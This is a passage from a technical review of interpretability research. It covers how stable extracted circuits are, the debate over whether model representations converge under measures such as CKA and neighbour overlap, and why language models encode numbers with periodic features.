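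| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt but not very specific to their tasks. Switching off the circuit for one task hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons mattered from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of SAE features in one model, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

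The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an overlap (shared components as a fraction of all those in either circuit) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two random sets, each with a tenth of the components, would overlap by about 0.05.

Some of the variation between prompts is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that the model got right. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate clusters, depending on whether the repeated name came first in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") or second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John"). A single circuit for the task would hide this difference. Circuits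 for different prompts can also share important features. For concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that the peripheral parts of circuits differed between prompts, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether such differences mean the model computes something different. Their task is close to the one that defines induction heads. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three repetitions of each.

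Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for words in different frequency bands. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. When the researchers ran each circuit on words from the other bands, the connections that seemed specific to one band helped with the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions with words from the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

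They attribute this to the model having several routes for the same information. The extraction method removes connections one at a time, and once it removes one route, it has to keep another. Small differences between prompts can determine which route remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In these transformers, the circuits for the two cues differed in function as well as structure.

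Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including those that the method had rejected. This shortcut raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points and would have hidden the findings above. The results apply only to connections between whole components, so the model might still process common and rare words differently inside a head or MLP block.

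*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied many choices at once, including the extraction objective, the way of corrupting prompts, the measure of success and the size of the circuit. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01), and the paper explicitly rejects the idea that they are one mechanism in different forms.

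The two results may be compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method and the other study used more than one. A single method can find equivalent circuits from different inputs even though different methods find circuits that behave differently. But *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only one model and one task, so it can't show how common this is.

### What this does to comparisons between models

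If circuits vary this much within one model, a difference between the circuits of two models may not reflect a difference between the models themselves. As with image models, researchers need that variation as a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calls for routine reporting of how stable circuits are. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. By their standard, the study by Tigges and colleagues is incomplete, because they did not test whether the changes they saw in individual components affected the computation.

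Similar circuits can also mislead, because a model may use the same components for many unrelated tasks. An earlier study found that two different tasks used 78% of the same attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between tasks as unrelated as addition and science questions. Likewise, if two models both rely on their early MLP blocks for addition, they may simply rely on those blocks for everything. A fair comparison would check whether one model's addition circuit resembles the other model's addition circuit more than it resembles the other model's circuits for unrelated tasks.

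The number of components that prompts share also changes during training. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public checkpoints, Li and Subramani found that prompts shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens and fewer later. Two models may therefore differ because one has trained for longer.

The most convincing test Bayat Makou and colleagues used was to run one circuit on another's inputs. This test can't be applied directly between models. The order of heads is arbitrary, so a connection between two numbered heads in one model has no given counterpart in another. Researchers first have to establish some correspondence between the models, as Universal Circuits does for vision models.

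Induction heads and previous-token heads avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers identify them by giving every head in a model the same fixed test, so they don't have to choose an extraction method or a threshold for which connections to keep. This is one reason the evidence that these heads recur is much better than the evidence for any larger circuit. However, this kind of evidence is available only for functions simple enough to define in advance.

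## Do whole representations become more alike as models improve?

Matching heads or neurons only works if the two networks have parts that correspond. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing which inputs a layer represents as similar. If two networks both represent a photograph of a cat as similar to one of a dog and different from one of a bus, their layers are alike in that respect, whatever the individual neurons do. By this kind of measure, more capable models seem more alike. In 2026, researchers began to dispute how much of that trend comes from the measures themselves.

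### Two ways to compare layers

Running n inputs through a network gives a matrix X of one layer's activations, with a row for each input. The dot products between rows form an n × n table, XXᵀ, however many neurons the layer has. A second network with activations Y gives a table of the same size, so one can compare the two tables directly. The networks can even take different kinds of input, such as photographs for one and captions for the other, as long as each photograph has its own caption.

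Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is the cosine between the two tables, after subtracting each neuron's average activation:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, it takes the k nearest inputs in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and counts how many are on both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

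The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each layer has a single neuron, so that every input is a point on a line and CKA is just the squared correlation:

| Network A | Network B | CKA | Overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0, dog 1, car 10, bus 11, pear 20, plum 21 | cat 0, dog 1, pear 10, plum 11, car 20, bus 21 | 0.25 | 1 |
| cat 0, dog 1, cow 3, car 20, bus 21, van 23 | cat 0, cow 1, dog 3, car 20, van 21, bus 23 | 0.97 | 0 |

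In the first row, the vehicles and the fruit have swapped places, but every input keeps its nearest neighbour. In the second row, the animals and vehicles stay where they were, but every input has a new nearest neighbour.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

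"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in design and training method. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly. The paper then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images.

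The highest overlap was only 0.16. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from full overlap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of this convergence. The more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to reach it. Training also favours simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their extra capacity in different ways.

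They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data and capacity, its representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together. If pictures and descriptions both recorded every event completely, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the tables of dot products. Real captions leave a lot out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions raised the overlap.

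### Wider and deeper models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models would get higher similarity scores even if their representations had nothing in common.

To see why, fill X and Y with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, for n inputs and d neurons in each network. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, so its square averages n, and ‖XᵀY‖² is about d²n. The matrix XᵀX has similar entries off its diagonal, but its d diagonal entries are each about n, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn² + d²n. Therefore

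chance CKA ≈ d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

This chance level is 0.8 with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and 0.43 with 768 neurons and the same number of inputs. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the number of neurons and is about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. P is calculated as (Σλ)²/Σλ² from the variances λ along the layer's main directions. If both layers effectively use 50 directions, chance CKA for 1,024 inputs is about 0.05. A chance level of 0.8 is therefore an extreme case, but the level still differs between models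 and can grow with their size.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5σ above the mean and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2σ. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar.

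Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibrating the score:

1. Compute the score s for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times (200 in their simulations) and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
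4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, on the same kind of data that Huh and colleagues had used. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the best rotation between the two spaces, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours, however, didn't match between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which, without converging on the overall geometry.

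### What counts as local

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are roughly the nearest 1%. Among 15 million inputs, the nearest 1% would be 150,000, which most people would not call a local neighbourhood.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million while keeping k at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlaps between two vision models or two language models remained at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was instead set to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models was stable.

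In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car image in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model is a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that the drop in agreement comes at least partly from the change of scale, since the nearest ten of 15 million are much closer than the nearest ten of 1,024. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Koepke and colleagues also treat larger collections as a test of finer detail. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues describe is largely what Koepke and colleagues call coarse agreement.

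Longer captions don't remove the difference. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. CKA was then 83–92% of its level between vision models. For RSA, which compares the full ranking of distances, the figure was only 51–58%.

It is also unclear whether better language models continue to match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models matched vision models less closely than their reasoning scores would predict, based on the trend in Huh and colleagues' models. The trend partly continued for scores on next-word prediction and common sense tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer language models if the captions are informative enough.

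Alignment depends on more than model size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that learns by predicting representations instead of the next token. Its overlap with vision was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. The small model learned from text that accompanied images on the web, which may have helped. But the text half of CLIP, which also learned from captions, scored 0.124, so the training method probably matters too.

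### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues changed two properties at once when comparing neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these properties, You and colleagues wanted a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances.

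They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all n inputs. This tree always has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After calibration, the score was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

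weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / t)

after putting the lengths on a common scale. At t = 0.01, a difference of 1% in length cuts the weight to 0.37. Only about 6% of the original agreement then remained for both neighbours and trees. Some drop is unavoidable with such a strict rule. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, locally and globally, much more than on distances.

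The tree is a poor test of global structure, however. Shi and colleagues prove that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which connect one cluster to another, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models. The result about distances also holds for neighbours, so it doesn't depend on the tree.

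### Calibration may remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend disappeared for the reason Gröger and colleagues gave. Calibration subtracts the highest score that shuffled data produces in any pair of layers. For CKA, that score tends to come from the layers that use the most directions, which may not be the layers where the models match.

Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Calibration changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model now looks less aligned. But its high threshold may come from a different layer than its best score. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

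Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

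The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. Calibration hardly changed the trend for a version of CKA whose chance level is zero in every layer.

This doesn't show that global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant on its own. The trends also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each activation vector to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out this minor step, the trends in the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Those trends are therefore weak evidence for or against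 global convergence.

Calibration is still the right way to test whether a best score is higher than chance. It is less suited to comparing models of different sizes, because the threshold can change for reasons unrelated to how well the representations match. It remains unclear whether larger models converge globally.

### Untrained models that look more alike

A high score between trained models need not come from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded its activations at the last token of each problem. They then did the same with randomly initialised models and averaged the scores over all 91 pairs:

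| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang infer that training pushes models apart, and that the similarity left afterwards is a residue of shared architecture and shared data.

Chance alone can't explain the result, since it would give a neighbour overlap of 5/799, or about 0.006. The untrained models must have a good deal in common, most likely because of the text itself. Heap and colleagues' work on SAEs suggests that much of the text's structure can survive random weights, so two problems that share many words or the same format will probably end up close together. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with quite different formats, which would help any two random networks agree.

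As with Brown and colleagues' image classifiers, training may replace this superficial similarity with something more specific. In that case, the inference is right that training makes the models less alike by these measures. But its second part doesn't follow, because two models could both lose the similarity based on shared words and learn the same new structure, yet still score lower than before. Comparing trained models with untrained ones could test whether the remaining similarity is only a residue. If it is, a trained model should resemble an untrained one about as much as it resembles another trained one.

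The trained score also depends heavily on the choice of layers. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained average. For deep layers, they report 0.917 in one analysis. In another, they report 0.274 for the layers after the point where a simple classifier can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. Because the scores vary so much, a single average is weak evidence of whether training makes models more or less alike.

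They also cite a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer as evidence that the similarity develops in later layers. But even unrelated activations should have an average CKA of at least 1/799, or about 0.001. A score of 0.000 more likely means that the prompts all ended with the same token, which would leave no variation to compare.

The Platonic hypothesis says that trained models become more alike as they become more capable, which could be true even if models become less alike early in training. The comparison is a bigger problem for treating a high CKA between two trained models as evidence that they learned the same thing.

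### Similar inputs, different features

Two networks can agree perfectly about which inputs are similar and still have no features in common. Suppose each of the following features has its own neuron, which outputs 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise:

| Input | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | flies, is a robin | has a backbone, lays eggs |
| Bat | flies, is a bat | has a backbone, is nocturnal |
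| Moth | flies, is a moth | lays eggs, is nocturnal |

In both networks, each animal has two features and shares exactly one with each of the others. The tables of dot products are therefore identical, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and CKA is 1. Adding an owl would reveal the difference, because it shares one feature with each of the other animals in network A and two features with each in network B. More varied inputs rule out more of these coincidences. But both measures ignore rotations, so adding inputs can't rule out that the two representations differ by one.

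Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, nevertheless argue that representations align because networks share features. In their model, a representation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the few attributes an input has, plus noise. Every network has the same attributes but its own weights and directions. They prove that, if noise and interference are small enough, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every network, although the exact distances can differ. This would explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances do.

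As evidence, they trained SAEs on many models and found that the SAE features often aligned better across vision and language than the original activations did. They also suggest that wider models may score higher because having more dimensions allows the directions for different attributes to be closer to right angles, which reduces interference. If so, part of the effect of width is real.

However, they infer shared neighbours from shared attributes, and the reverse inference doesn't automatically hold. In their model, closeness depends on how many attributes two inputs share, and that number doesn't reveal which attributes they are, as the three animals show. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar point using a long-standing problem in philosophy. If a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor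 light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". They argue that we also need to know how the rest of the system uses the state, which for neural networks requires studying the mechanism.

Alignment scores describe a layer's activations but not how later layers use them. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to tell from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, which suggests that models can share information they hardly use. The evidence is weak, since the classifier did only slightly better than guessing and may have missed the directions that matter.

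A low score also doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. The two XOR networks described at the start give identical answers to all four inputs, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.04.

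## What makes the same structure appear in different networks?

Separately trained networks have no contact with each other, so any structure they share must come from something their training had in common. That could be the statistics of the data, the way a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the demands of the task, the architecture, the optimiser, or regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights). Comparisons between seeds keep all of these fixed, so they can't show which one is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change one and leave the others alone:

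| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Data statistics | Remove one kind of pattern from the training text |
| Tokenisation | Cut the same text into tokens differently |
| Task | Change what the network has to compute, such as addition in another number base |
| Architecture | Train another kind of network on identical data |
| Optimiser | Train the same network on the same data with another optimiser |
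| Regularisation | Change only the strength or form of the penalty |

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, ran all of these except the last on the way language models represent numbers.

### Periodic codes for numbers

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The Llama 3 tokeniser has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that uses it has 1,000 number vectors, e(0) to e(999). Nothing in the architecture puts them in order. To see whether they nevertheless change rhythmically as n increases, one can multiply them by a wave of period T and add up the results:

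F = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T)

Here N is the number of vectors, and the squared length of F is the power at period T. If some coordinates rise and fall once every ten numbers, the power spikes at T = 10.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports such spikes in GPT-2 XL and other pretrained models. The spikes seem useful, because models trained on addition from scratch did worse than pretrained ones until the researchers gave them pretrained number embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Every pair of models had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, but not in their embeddings of random word pieces.

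Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba-type models, LSTMs (an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward), and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The spectrum has the same spikes even without a model, if one represents each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others. A network could therefore have the spikes just because its embeddings reflect how common each number is.

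### Spectral and geometric convergence

Fu and colleagues distinguish two levels at which networks can agree. In spectral convergence, the networks' number embeddings have spikes at the same periods. In geometric convergence, a linear probe can also read the remainder when a number n is divided by T (for T = 10, the last digit). The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each possible remainder a score (a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant) and picks the highest-scoring one.

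They prove that the first level is necessary for the second but not sufficient. Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. But however large Φ_T is, for some embeddings no linear probe beats chance by more than a tiny amount.

The first half holds because Φ_T/N is the variance between the average embeddings of the T remainder classes. If it is zero, all the classes have the same average, and a logistic regression fitted to them does best by ignoring the embedding. (Strictly, some other linear rule might still beat guessing. The classes {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} have the same average, but a cut at zero sorts four of the six points correctly.)

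For the second half, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below it. They then make the embedding a single number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Take the numbers 0 to 24 with T = 5 and A = 1:

| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.1 | e(n) with B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 13 |
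| 9 | 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 23 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 43 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 44 |

With B = 0.1, numbers with remainder 3 lie between 3.0 and 3.4 and those with remainder 4 lie between 4.0 and 4.4, so a probe can separate them perfectly. With B = 10, the remainders cycle through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the line. A linear probe can only cut the line into five stretches, one per remainder, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right (36%, compared with 20% for guessing). With 1,000 numbers, the limit falls to 20.4%. Yet Φ₅ is 50 in both cases, because the term Bm adds the same amount to the average of every class.

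Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can use whichever directions work best. Its performance depends on the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, along the best direction. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

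They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe:

| | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | chance | chance |
| Token frequencies alone | Yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the token frequencies, so its embeddings may reflect little about numbers except how common they are. For the same reason, the 63 shared frequencies are evidence only of spectral convergence. Štefánik and colleagues also found that distances between number embeddings match across models better than distances between embeddings of random word pieces. This is better evidence of a shared geometry.

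The probe measures whether the embeddings are arranged so that one linear rule per remainder is enough, so a low κ does not mean that the information is missing. The transformer scored 85.4 at T = 10 but only 63.5 at T = 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5. Merging the T = 10 probe's answers in pairs (3 with 8, 4 with 9 and so on) would give a κ of at least 83 at T = 5.

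### Removing patterns from the text

To find which patterns in the text produce this arrangement, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered data:

| Change | What it removes | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to each other | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to each other | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0 |
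| No other number visible | All interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | Longer-range patterns | 72.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | Everything beyond neighbouring tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | The link between a number and the text around it | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random by overall frequency | Everything except how common each number is | chance |

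The spikes stayed almost the same in every row, so token frequencies are enough to produce the spectrum. The geometry, however, depends on several patterns that partly compensate for each other. A transformer can learn some of this geometry from the words around a number and some from other numbers nearby.

The researchers did not completely separate these two sources. To keep numbers from interacting, they cut off the model's context halfway between one number and the next, which also shortens the context wherever numbers are close together. The shorter context may account for some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0.

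Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the first and last of these models on addition, and the one with the better geometry learned much faster. This doesn't show that the geometry itself helped, because the other model's training data before fine-tuning had no numbers in meaningful places.

### Changing the network and the optimiser

With the data fixed, the κ at T = 10 for different architectures and optimisers was:

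| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tried | near 0 |

Muon is a recent optimiser that evens out the size of each weight update across directions. It gave better geometry than AdamW in two architectures and slightly worse geometry in the third, while the spectrum hardly changed. Which optimiser gives better geometry therefore depends on the architecture.

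The LSTM is a less exact comparison because it had only 232 million parameters. But AdamW worked for the other three designs, and an LSTM with 4 layers did no better or worse than one with 12, so the optimiser and size probably don't explain its failure. Adding residual connections gave the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, and it then reached a κ of 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. It still read text one token at a time, so recurrence alone can't have caused the failure. Residual connections aren't necessary, because word2vec, a simple word-embedding method with no stack of layers, scored 29.3 at T = 10.

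The optimiser also affects which features networks learn on tasks other than arithmetic. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks that could predict the right label from either of two features. The feature they relied on more depended on the optimiser, even when the training data was identical. In the paper's theory, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between networks trained with Muon, Adam and plain gradient descent under matched architectures and training budgets. Two networks may therefore learn the same features partly because they were trained with the same optimiser.

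There is less evidence on regularisation. AdamW's weight decay made attention heads match better across seeds, but nobody has varied it in the experiments on numbers.

### When addition requires remainders

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on nothing but addition, which removes natural text and its round numbers as a cause. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser cut them into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 700,600, for example, the network has to produce two tokens:

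456 + 600 = 1056, so it writes 056 and carries 1

123 + 700 + 1 = 824

Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the network drops any thousands. Networks trained with either optimiser had sharp spikes at the expected periods, and probes for T = 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect.

When every number and every sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around. The spectra varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of two seeds produced a model that could add numbers it hadn't seen. The 1,000 number tokens were the same as before, so a shared vocabulary isn't enough to make networks converge on the same structure.

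These two tasks also differ in the number of possible sums, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenisers on six-digit addition. Only networks whose tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits learned the periods. The other tokeniser gave most numbers their own token, which removed the wrap-around but also made each token much rarer in training. Either change could explain the result.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separates input tokenisation from answer tokenisation. In models that had to write the answer in fragments, probes found only the units digit. This suggests that tokenisation matters partly because it determines what the network must predict at each step.

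To test whether the periods come from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition in other bases. Base 10 gave perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 gave none, and its spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way. The comparison shows that the base affects the periods. The explanation for base 16 is more tentative, because addition modulo a prime can't be split either, yet networks trained on it reliably learn waves.

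A network may not learn such a structure even when it would help with the task. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two ways of training a transformer to multiply. One model was trained with implicit chain-of-thought, which shows the intermediate steps at first and gradually removes them. Its representations of the digits formed a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. In a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, the representations had no obvious pattern.

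A network can therefore learn to represent numbers with the same periods either from patterns in ordinary text or from having to add numbers in pieces. Two networks that share this structure may have learned it for different reasons.

### Why months form a circle

These experiments identify causes but don't explain why the result should be made of waves. For some groups of words, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the waves from the text. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. Then

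Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Earlier work had shown that embeddings like those of word2vec consist of the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues assume that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words on some scale, such as the number of months between them. They call this translation symmetry.

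Here is an invented table for the seasons, in which a season scores 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.4 with its opposite:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1.4 times the same list, and the same is true of (0, 1, 0, −1). These two lists are the strongest patterns. Used as coordinates, they place the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in the right order around a circle. The faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) is multiplied by only 0.2, so it adds a much smaller ripple. Any table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors, and the numbers in the table determine only how strong each wave is.

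The theory predicts that months form a circle and historical years form an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also shows that the circle of months ripples in a third dimension.

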